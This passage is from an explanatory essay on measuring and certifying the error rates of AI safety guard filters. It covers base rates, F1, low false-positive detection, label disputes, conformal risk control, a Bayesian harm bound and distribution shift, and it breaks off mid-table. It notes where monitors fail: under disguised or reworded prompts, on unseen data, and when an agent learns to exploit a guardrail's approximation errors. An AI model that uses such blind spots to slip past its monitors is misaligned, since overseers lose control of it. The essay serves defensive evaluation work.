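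*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI on its input filter, gives an average false positive rate of 4.3% and an average miss rate of 9.5% over seven public test sets. Suppose those rates held in traffic with one harmful prompt in 10,000. In a million prompts, the guard would catch about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 43,000 harmless ones, so about 1 in 480 blocked prompts would be harmful.

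The problem is familiar from intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in a computer system's logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every one of those records and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of the others, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

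This conclusion depends partly on who handles the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who would soon ignore the detector if half of its alarms were false. He had no experiments on security staff to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants.

A guardian filter can act without anyone reading its alarms, and a false positive adds little expense if the filter only sends the item to a slower, more careful check. The invented filter would send about 1% of all traffic to that check. Even if the check cost ten times as much per item as the filter, it would add only about 10% to the cost of filtering. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related reply for intrusion detection. It proposes policies for responding to signals, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes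 the detector useless.

The reply is convincing when the second check is automatic, but less so when people do it. If the million exchanges were one day's traffic and each review took a minute, reviewers would spend 167 hours a day on 10,036 flagged items and could find at most 37 harmful ones. Axelsson expected people to stop paying attention under those conditions. The second check also never receives the 63 harmful items the filter let through.

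A filter with low precision can still be worth running. In the earlier calculation, where a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the best threshold for the invented filter was 2.15, where fewer than 3 in 1,000 blocks are correct. To make half of all blocks correct, an operator would have to raise the threshold to about 5.4, where the filter detects about 1 in 3,000 harmful items.

### Why F1 moves with the base rate

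Many evaluations of guards report F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. In terms of the four outcomes,

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so harmless items that pass can't inflate F1 as they inflate accuracy. But a test with more harmless items still produces more false positives, which lower F1. The table shows the invented filter's results at the same threshold on four mixes of harmful and harmless items.

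| Harmful share | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 68% | 97% | 54% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 80% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 27% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.37% | 0.73% |

As the harmful share falls, accuracy rises and F1 drops, even though the filter makes the same decisions about the same kinds of item. A useless filter can also have a higher F1 than the invented filter. On the half-harmful set, a filter that blocks everything scores 67%, compared with 54% for the invented one.

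NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports both accuracy and F1 for a guard released in June 2026. On the WildGuard test set, the guard has an accuracy of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.85 for prompts, against 0.92 and 0.77 for replies. It has higher accuracy on replies despite its lower F1, probably in large part because a smaller share of the replies are harmful. Accuracy gives the total share of errors, and combining that with F1 gives the share of true positives, so roughly 40% to 54% of the prompts must be harmful but only 13% to 21% of the replies.

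On MM-SafetyBench, a set of prompts with images, the same guard has an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71. These figures are what we would expect if the set contained only harmful prompts. False positives would then be impossible, so precision would be 100%, recall would equal accuracy, and F1 would be 2 × 0.55 / 1.55, or 0.71. In that case the guard missed 45% of the harmful prompts, which would be hard to guess from the F1 alone.

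### Detection at a low false positive rate

The AUROC does not change with the base rate. But it averages a filter's detection rate over every false positive rate, so two filters with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at the low false positive rates operators use, as the earlier example showed.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected to judging membership inference attacks by accuracy or AUROC. These attacks try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data and, like a filter, compute a score and apply a threshold. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that is certain about 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to privacy, and its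 AUROC is only about 0.51. They also tested a simple real attack that was right 60% of the time on a balanced set but detected none of the training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

They recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible. *LeakBoost* (2026) states that recent work on these attacks conventionally focuses on low false positive rates, and it treats the AUROC as supplementary.

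Unlike someone attacking privacy, who can ignore the examples that the attack misses, a filter's operator can't ignore harm that the filter misses. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guards, calls recall the critical metric for that reason, and reports a recall of 84% for the best of them. But recall alone is a poor guide, because a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. For an operator with a false positive budget, the useful figure is the detection rate within that budget.

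Developers seldom publish a filter's false positive rate. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's comparison of security filters, found that it was the rarest metric in competitors' published results, while F1 and recall were the most common. GuardBench, a guard leaderboard covering 40 datasets, shows its results as F1.

A stated false positive rate also needs a description of the harmless items used to measure it. NVIDIA ran its guard on three general tests of image understanding, which it assumed to be entirely harmless. The guard flagged 3% of the items in one test, 6% in another and 0.1% in the third.

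### Disputed labels

All of these measures treat the test set's labels as correct, but people often disagree about what is harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026), people relabeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training and testing guards. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts, so a filter that agreed perfectly with the new annotators would have an accuracy of 72% against the old labels. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that were difficult for other classifiers, so agreement on typical prompts is probably higher.

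Automated labelling doesn't remove the problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that pairs of language models disagreed on the labels for 10% to 20% of items from BeaverTails, another public safety dataset. Some disagreements aren't mistakes. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit in which many conflicts came from different definitions of harm or from borderline cases. A guard that follows one definition scores lower on a test set labelled according to another.

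High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the harmful items. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model both labelled 400 replies from a language model. They agreed on 90% of the replies, mainly because both called 325 of them safe. Of the 62 replies that Llama Guard called unsafe, the DeepSeek judge called 26 safe. The accuracy is 90% whichever set of labels is treated as the truth, but the detection rate is 58% for the DeepSeek judge measured against Llama Guard's labels and 73% for Llama Guard measured against the DeepSeek judge's.

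Wrong labels matter most when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 items labelled harmless in a test set are harmful. A perfect filter would block those 50, and the test would show a false positive rate of 0.5%, so nobody could use that set to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

Astroware reviewed its guard's remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled items. That may be right, but the company has an interest in the answer. Its method also favours the guard, because Astroware checked only the errors and not the wrong labels that match the guard's verdicts, so corrections can only raise the score.

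### Test items seen in training

A model can do well on a test by remembering items from its training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a version of a general language model trained partly on the questions from six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, while a version trained only on other material averaged 42.5%. Filters can have the same problem because developers usually build them on public language models. According to *Gate AI*, the pretraining data of any modern base model almost certainly includes the popular public datasets of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads.

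*GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a prompt-injection detector, had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on JBB-Behaviors, which it had not seen. Memorisation may explain only part of the gap, since JBB-Behaviors may contain a kind of item that the detector was never meant to flag. The ten guards tested in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also did much worse on newly written prompts, possibly because of memorisation.

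A filter's test score can be inflated even if no test item appears in its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test items came from the same datasets, as is usual, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. On six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by about 1 to 25 percentage points.

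Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, attributes the gap partly to clues about which dataset an item came from. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe that recognises the format of a company's old emails can label them benign without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, which shows that such clues were common.

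### Averages over different kinds of harm

A single detection rate also averages over different kinds of harm, and a filter may detect some kinds much better than others. Suppose that 90% of the harmful items in a test are insults, of which the filter catches 40%, and 10% are requests for help with weapons, of which it catches 10%. Its overall detection rate is 37%, the same as the invented filter's, but it misses nine in ten of the weapons requests, which is a serious problem for an operator who worries mainly about weapons. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark built from the safety policies of many domains, found that guards' performance varied widely between risk categories. Axelsson described a similar spread in intrusion detection, where the best detector in one large evaluation caught between about 20% and 90% of attacks.

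### A leaderboard with both error rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compares current guards on 7,232 public prompts in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. It ranks the guards by average F1 but also reports their recall and their specificity, the share of safe content they let through. Readers can calculate both error rates from these figures, since the false negative rate is one minus the recall and the false positive rate is one minus the specificity.

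The headline F1 gives equal weight to three datasets with very different shares of harmful prompts. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both would have an F1 of about 70% on ToxicChat and 92% on XSTest. The comparison also reduces each guard's output to a safe or unsafe verdict, which gives one operating point per guard on each dataset. If one guard has a higher recall and another a higher specificity, the results can't show which would detect more at the same false positive rate.

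Artificial Analysis produced the comparison "in partnership with NVIDIA", which has several guards in it. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, but does not disclose whether NVIDIA paid for it. The two companies are also connected through Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, which ranks AI models rather than filters. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the index uses a list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed.

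Artificial Analysis published the instructions it gave to the guards, so others can check the set-up for bias. It ran NVIDIA's guards with NVIDIA's own templates. IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard need a policy from the operator, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. Different wording in those policies could have changed the three guards' error rates and their places in the ranking.

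## What can be proved about the error rates at a fixed threshold?

A test measures a filter's error rates on a sample, but an operator wants to know its error rates on future items. Proving anything about those rates from the test requires an assumption about where the items come from, usually exchangeability. The test items and the next item to arrive are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, so the next item could just as well have been any of the test items. Some results need the stronger condition that the items are drawn independently from one fixed population.

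A bound on the miss rate requires future harmful items to come from the same source as the harmful test items, and a bound on the false positive rate requires the same of harmless items. The base rate can therefore change without affecting either bound. The assumption about sources puts no conditions on the quality of the scoring model or the distribution of its scores. It fails if the harmful or harmless items themselves change, or if people rewrite their prompts to get past the filter.

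### A threshold fixed before the test

Suppose an operator fixes the threshold, then tests the filter on *n* independent harmful items, and the filter blocks them all. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 1% and 299 items, the chance is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A higher miss rate would make it even lower, so an operator whose filter blocks all 299 items can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

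The number of items needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*), which is roughly 3 / *m*. The same calculation works for false positives. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% requires a test on 2,995 harmless items in which the filter blocks none. A test on 50 items with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 5.8%.

The 95% means that a bad filter passes the test at most 5% of the time, not that a particular filter has a 95% chance of being good. If a developer tries 20 filters that each miss exactly 1% of harmful items, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The same problem arises when someone tries 20 thresholds and reports the best.

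A good filter can also fail this test, since one with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of blocking all 299 items. A larger test can allow for some errors. One miss in 473 items, or two in 628, also shows a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For any other count, statisticians use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that few misses or fewer. Three misses in 299 items give a measured miss rate of 1.0% and an upper limit of about 2.6%.

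Harmful items are hard to sample. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about 3 million exchanges to find 299 harmful ones. Most tests instead use prompts that people wrote or collected for the purpose, so the bound applies only to future prompts from that source. Ten rewordings of the same request count for less than ten independent items.

A proven miss rate is useful only if the false positive rate is also tolerable. For example, the invented filter in the earlier calculation has to block 63% of harmless items to miss only 1% of harmful ones.

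### The quantile rule

Operators often choose the threshold from the scores in their threshold-setting data, so it may fit chance features of that sample. A threshold chosen by the quantile rule still carries a guarantee.

In the simplest case, the operator scores 99 harmless items and blocks any new item that scores higher than all of them. If the new item is also harmless, the 100 items are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the filter blocks a harmless new item is therefore 1 in 100.

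With *n* harmless items and a target rate *α*, the operator multiplies *α* by *n* + 1 and rounds down to a whole number *k*. The filter then blocks anything that scores higher than the *k*th highest of the *n* scores. A new harmless item is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top *k* is *k* / (*n* + 1), which is at most *α*. With 10,000 items and a target of 1%, *k* is 100, much as in the false positive budget described earlier. With fewer than 99 items, *k* is 0, and only a threshold that blocks nothing meets a 1% target.

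This guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, as well as over the new item. With 99 items, the chosen threshold has a 37% chance of an actual false positive rate above 1%, and a 5% chance of a rate above 3%. The average is still 1% because other samples give thresholds with rates below 1%.

An operator who wants confidence about the specific threshold in use needs more data or a higher threshold. If the filter blocks only items that score above the highest of 299 harmless scores, its false positive rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. With 10,000 harmless scores, the operator would set the threshold at about the 84th highest instead of the 100th. For the invented filter, the higher threshold lowers the detection rate only slightly, from 37% to 35%.

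In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the quantile rule on three models that score emails for phishing. They set the threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. For comparison, they also set a threshold in the ordinary way, on a separate validation set.

| Scoring model | Method | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | Ordinary | 0.8% | 99.6% |
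| BERT, trained on the task | Quantile rule | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Quantile rule | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Quantile rule | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The two methods differ most for the models with the fewest distinct scores, Claude with 11 and GPT-4o with 10. Many emails were therefore tied, and moving the threshold past a score changed the decision for every email with that score. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain Claude's 4.0%. The ordinary threshold probably fell on a score that many legitimate emails shared, so the filter blocked them all.

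The quantile rule avoids this by counting every tie against blocking, but with GPT-4o it had to skip a large group of tied scores, which cut the detection rate by a third. A finer score helps. When Bista and colleagues averaged three GPT-4o runs with some randomness, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105 and the detection rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, with almost no change in false positives. The scoring model also has to stay fixed after the operator sets the threshold, so each update requires a new threshold.

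### Conformal risk control

The quantile rule is a conformal prediction method. It treats each item as either an error or not, but some errors are matters of degree, such as the share of a reply's harmful sentences that a filter misses. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the rule to any bounded loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious.

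For a loss between 0 and 1, the operator chooses the least cautious threshold at which

(total loss on the *n* items + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 999 harmful items, a loss of 1 for each miss and a target of 1%, the inequality holds only if the filter misses at most 9 items. The operator therefore picks the highest threshold that meets this limit.

The proof depends on the extra 1 in the formula. An operator who could also see the new item could choose the least cautious threshold with an average loss of at most *α* over all *n* + 1 items. The new item is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most *α*. A real operator can't see the new item, so the formula counts its loss as the worst possible. This makes the real threshold at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. Since more caution cannot increase the loss, the expected loss at the real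 threshold is also at most *α*.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the average, as with the quantile rule, is taken over both the threshold-setting data and the new item. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to set a threshold for marking tumours, with a target of missing at most 10% of tumour pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

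The rule also fails for losses that can rise as the filter becomes more cautious. One example is the share of blocked items that are harmless, which can rise or fall as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses of this kind the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method, offers a stronger guarantee. It aims for a setting whose true error rate is at most *α* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. Only the data used to set the threshold are random here. If an operator chooses 5% for *δ*, at most 5% of draws of those data will produce a threshold that misses the target. The method assumes independent draws, but it also works for losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases.

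The operator first lists the candidate thresholds, then runs a statistical test on each one. The test computes how surprising the data would be if the error rate were above the target. The operator certifies a threshold only if the data are surprising enough to reject that hypothesis. Each additional test adds another chance of a false certificate, so the procedure has to correct for the number of tests.

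The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides *δ* by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. A candidate that misses no harmful items then needs 597 of them, instead of 299, to show that its miss rate is below 1%.

A more efficient method tests the candidates in an order the operator fixed beforehand, usually from most to least cautious, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the procedure can't certify any bad threshold without certifying the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

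The statistical test also affects how much data the operator needs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies this ordered search to language models that answer only when a reliability score is high enough. One of its three bounds adds a margin of √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*) to the measured error rate. Even with no errors in the sample, this bound needs at least 18,445 items to certify an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, while the exact binomial calculation needs 299.

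### Certifying a guard without a score

Some guards output only a verdict, so the operator has no threshold to choose. But if the guard is a general-purpose language model, the operator can change its written instructions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) treats each version of the instructions as a candidate in Learn then Test.

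The first procedure, CPS, uses an automatic prompt optimizer to write a fixed pool of candidate instructions from training data. It then runs each candidate on separate data and computes the exact binomial upper limit on its miss rate, with a Bonferroni correction for the size of the pool. Among the candidates whose limit is within the target, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless prompts. If none qualifies, it returns nothing.

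The pool may contain no good candidate, so their second procedure, CRISP, rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results. Instructions rewritten often enough against the same test data will eventually fit chance patterns in it, so CRISP limits what the search can learn from the protected data. It tests a candidate on the protected data only if the candidate already looks good enough on the training data, and it returns either confirmation that the training estimate held up or a rounded figure. Each rounded figure uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

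Jawad and colleagues tested the method on four datasets covering planted instructions, leaks of an application's hidden instructions, and disclosure of sensitive information. The chosen guards stayed within the target miss rate on held-out items. Because those items came from the same datasets, the experiment confirms only that the method works when its assumption holds, not that the assumption holds for a deployed guard.

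### CARE and its tests on other datasets

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a layer that checks a language model's summaries of medical texts, and tests it both with and without the assumption. The layer flags passages for a clinician to review instead of blocking them, but it sets its thresholds with the same two methods.

The first part of CARE looks for summary sentences that the source doesn't support. A cheap language model scores each sentence, and CARE flags those at or below a threshold set by conformal risk control. The loss is 1 if any unsupported sentence in a summary goes unflagged. The second part looks for important source sentences that the summary left out. It uses Learn then Test to choose a pair of thresholds from a grid of 441 pairs, one for a sentence's importance and one for how poorly the summary covers it. The loss is the share of omissions that CARE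 fails to highlight.

Both parts have a risk level of 0.15. For unsupported sentences, on average at most 15% of summaries contain one that CARE failed to flag. For omissions, the average share that CARE fails to highlight is at most 15%, with 95% confidence. Certifying the omission bound takes at least 19 documents, because 0.85^19 is the first power of 0.85 below 5%. Bedi and colleagues call the level a representative moderate target and do not present it as a clinical standard.

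On all five datasets, the average losses stayed within the level when the test documents came from the same dataset as the documents used to set the threshold. The losses were between 5.7% and 12.8% for unsupported sentences and between 2.0% and 10.4% for omissions. The share of source sentences that CARE highlighted varied widely. On the three datasets with the longest sources, it was between 62% and 72%, which leaves the clinician with most of the text to read.

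Bedi and colleagues then used the omission thresholds from each dataset on the other four without adjustment. The theorem no longer applied, but 19 of the 20 transfers stayed within 15%. The exception reached 15.5%, when thresholds set on private discharge summaries were used on hospital records from another source.

The transfers probably succeeded because the omission thresholds had losses of about 10% or less on their home datasets, which left a margin for some deterioration. A threshold set right at its target has no such margin. For example, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that jailbreak detection thresholds set on curated prompts exceeded a 5% false positive target on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 cases.

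CARE's guarantee also depends on who labels the errors. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds using labels from another language model, GPT-5. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations, the omission loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The sample is small, but a proof about GPT-5's labels doesn't extend to everyone's judgement of which omissions are important.

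### Why the guarantee does not cover each category or user

These guarantees all apply to an average over the whole population of items, which can hide poor results on one kind of harm, as in the earlier example of insults and weapons requests. If weapons requests are 5% of harmful items, a filter that catches all other harmful items can miss 20% of the weapons requests and still meet a 1% target for missed harmful items.

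This is because the proof of the quantile rule assumes that a new item is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. That may no longer hold once the operator knows that the item is about weapons or comes from a security researcher, since such items may tend to score higher or lower than the rest.

An operator can get a guarantee for each category by applying the rule to each separately, with its own data and threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate other software. It gives each part of a command, such as a payment recipient or a credential, its own threshold and risk budget, so a large number of harmless message texts can't offset errors about recipients.

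Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of ten categories, at 95% confidence for each, takes 2,990 harmful items with no misses. Being 95% confident about all ten at once takes 5,280 with the Bonferroni correction, again with no misses. Guarantees for individual users are harder still, because few users send enough labelled items to test. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for every possible input are generally impossible with finite data, though weaker ones are available for chosen topics or groups.

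### A rate per check is not a rate per conversation

A filter may check a conversation many times. If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless conversation, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 100 checks is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

Checks within a conversation are rarely independent, since a topic that raises one score tends to raise the next. If all 100 checks always gave the same result, the false-alarm rate per conversation would be 0.1%, the same as for a single check. However the checks depend on each other, the rate per conversation cannot exceed 10%, the sum of the 100 individual rates. The same arithmetic applies to misses. If each of 100 harmful replies independently has a 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

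To keep the rate per conversation at 1% in this way, the operator would need a rate of 0.01% per check, and showing that with 95% confidence takes 29,956 harmless checks without an error. The operator can instead treat each conversation as one item and use its highest score. The quantile rule then applies directly, and blocking only conversations that score higher than every one of 299 harmless conversations gives a rate below 1% per conversation with 95% confidence. This takes about as much data, since 299 conversations of 100 checks contain 29,900 checks, but the operator no longer has to assume anything about how the checks within a conversation depend on each other.

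Researchers have applied this idea to whole texts. CARE counts a summary as a failure if any unsupported sentence in it goes unflagged. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which has an off-the-shelf guard model check each claim as a language model writes it, bounds the risk of the finished output. But the guarantee then assumes that future texts are similar in length to those used to set the threshold. When Bedi and colleagues set CARE's threshold for unsupported sentences on short discharge summaries and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of the long summaries had an unflagged error, above the guarantee's limit of 15%.

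### Bounding the harm of a single action

The methods so far limit how often a filter is wrong across many items. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability that a particular action causes harm in its context. Their guardrail still rejects an action when its score exceeds a single threshold, but the score is meant to be an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

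The method starts from a list of theories about how the world works, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. The list can be infinite but must be countable. Each theory has a prior probability, which is updated by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. The method also needs harm to be defined so that each theory can predict its probability.

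Averaging the theories' predictions is risky because the true theory may be in the minority. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The safe choice is to follow the most worried member, or at least the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
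| C | 10% | 30% |

The average prediction is 4.2%, so a guardrail that rejects actions above 10% would allow this one. The cautious guardrail instead ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *c* of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. With *c* at 0.2, it drops theory C, because C's probability of 10% is less than a fifth of the total, and the bound is 2%. With *c* at 0.05, it keeps C, the bound is 30%, and the guardrail rejects the action.

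The bound holds if *c* is small enough. When the data come from the true theory, there is at least a 1 − *δ* chance that the theory's posterior probability never falls below *δ* times its prior. In that case, if *c* is smaller than that product, the true theory always stays among those kept, because the combined probability it is compared with is never more than 1. The highest prediction among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, for every action and at every time.

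This proof doesn't require exchangeable data, so it still applies when the agent's own behaviour changes what it observes. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for independent data from one source. That bound uses a single cautious theory, but it holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

They tried both bounds in a small simulated game designed so that reward conflicts with safety. An agent chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and it learns about the string from the rewards it receives. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and ends. Otherwise it lasts for up to 25 steps.

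Over 10,000 games per setting, the cautious guardrail with a very small *c* prevented most explosions, but it rejected almost every action and earned little reward. With *c* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the game often exploded. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the theories. There are 1,024 possible strings with equal priors, so 95% confidence requires *c* to be below about 0.00005. Only the overcautious settings therefore have a useful proof. For larger values of *c*, the measured bounds held more often than the theorem guarantees, but they usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of harm.

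Even if the bound is correct for each action, the risk of harm accumulates over repeated checks. A comparison guardrail that was given the true theory still allowed explosions in many games when its threshold was 0.1. If each of 25 actions independently has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 93%.

The bound is much harder to obtain for a real AI system. A list of theories rich enough to include the truth about people, software and chemistry would be enormous, and the guardrail would have to estimate the probability of every theory and search for the most worrying plausible one before each action. Giving the true theory a tiny prior doesn't solve the problem, because *c* then has to be tiny too, and more of the worrying theories count as plausible.

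One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the recording fails, the second theory fits better, even though it is the wrong one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the calculations, but the proof covers only the exact probabilities. An approximation can underestimate the risk of an action. They leave open how to correct for these errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

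## What happens to the error rates when the traffic changes?

Most of the guarantees described so far require future items to come from the same source as the test items, but real traffic rarely stays the same for long. A company may add a coding tool, gain users in a new country or rewrite its usage policy, and people keep inventing new ways to phrase harmful requests. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to tune or test a filter and the data it processes in use.

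The effect depends on what has changed. The table shows how several changes affect the invented filter. The filter's threshold is 2.326, and one item in 10,000 is harmful at the start.

| Change | False positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.37% |
| Harmful items become ten times as common | 1% | 37% | 3.6% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 37% | 0.11% |
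| Average harmful score falls from 2 to 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.09% |
| A new policy doubles the number of harmful items | 1% | 20% | 0.40% |

A change in the base rate doesn't affect either error rate, but it changes the precision. It also changes the best threshold for an operator who weighs the harm of false positives against that of false negatives.

New kinds of harmless text change the false positive rate. Programmers, for example, write about killing processes and exploiting caches, and a scoring model may give their requests higher scores than ordinary conversation. If harmless scores rise by 0.5 at a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, false blocks rise from about 10,000 to about 34,000 a day. New kinds of harmful text change the detection rate. If people start to disguise harmful requests as professional enquiries and their average score falls by 1, the filter misses 91% of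 them instead of 63%.

A change of policy changes the labels but not the text. The filter gives every item the same score and blocks the same items as before, but some of its decisions are now wrong. In the last row of the table, the operator forbids a kind of request that is as common as all the previously harmful items combined. These requests have an average score of 0.5, and the filter catches only 3.4% of them, so its overall detection rate drops to 20%.

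These changes often occur together. Lenin and colleagues ran HaloGuard 2.0 on six public test sets with the same blocking rule, because the source of a request is unknown when a guard is in use. On WildGuardTest it flagged 4.9% of the safe replies and missed 30.1% of the unsafe ones, while on Aegis 2.0 it flagged 27.0% and missed 7.9%. When they reviewed 3,107 errors by an earlier version of the guard, they traced 18.1% at least partly to a difference between their policy and the test set's.

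### Why the old test says so little about the new rates

A threshold divides all possible texts into those the filter blocks and those it passes. A test on harmless items measures how often the filter blocks texts from one source, and it may block harmless texts from another source far more often. A filter that blocked every text containing the word "poison" might have a false positive rate of 0.1% on general questions and 80% on questions from toxicologists. A larger test on general questions would estimate the 0.1% more precisely, but it would not measure the rate for toxicologists. The miss rate also depends on the source, so a test on harmful texts from one source does not measure how often the filter misses those from another.

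An operator who knows how much of the traffic has changed can still calculate an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the false positive rate was 1%, and 2% of harmless traffic is now new while the rest is the same as before. The new false positive rate is at most 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, which happens if the filter blocks all the new items. More generally, an error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new sources, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of texts.

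This limit is usually too loose to be useful. In the running example, raising the harmless scores by 0.5 gives a distance of about 20%. The limit on the false positive rate is then 21%, but the actual rate is 3.4%. The distance is also very hard to estimate for real text.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured what happens when a threshold set on tidy, curated prompts meets the prompts of real users. They tested four jailbreak detectors that use signals from inside a language model:

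- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- GradSafe works with gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, and compares them with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks in the model's activations for signs of refusal.
- A linear probe applies learned weights to the activations.

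For comparison, they added a simple filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. They ran every detector on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, which come from real users of a chatbot. The table gives the share of these prompts that each detector blocked.

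| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
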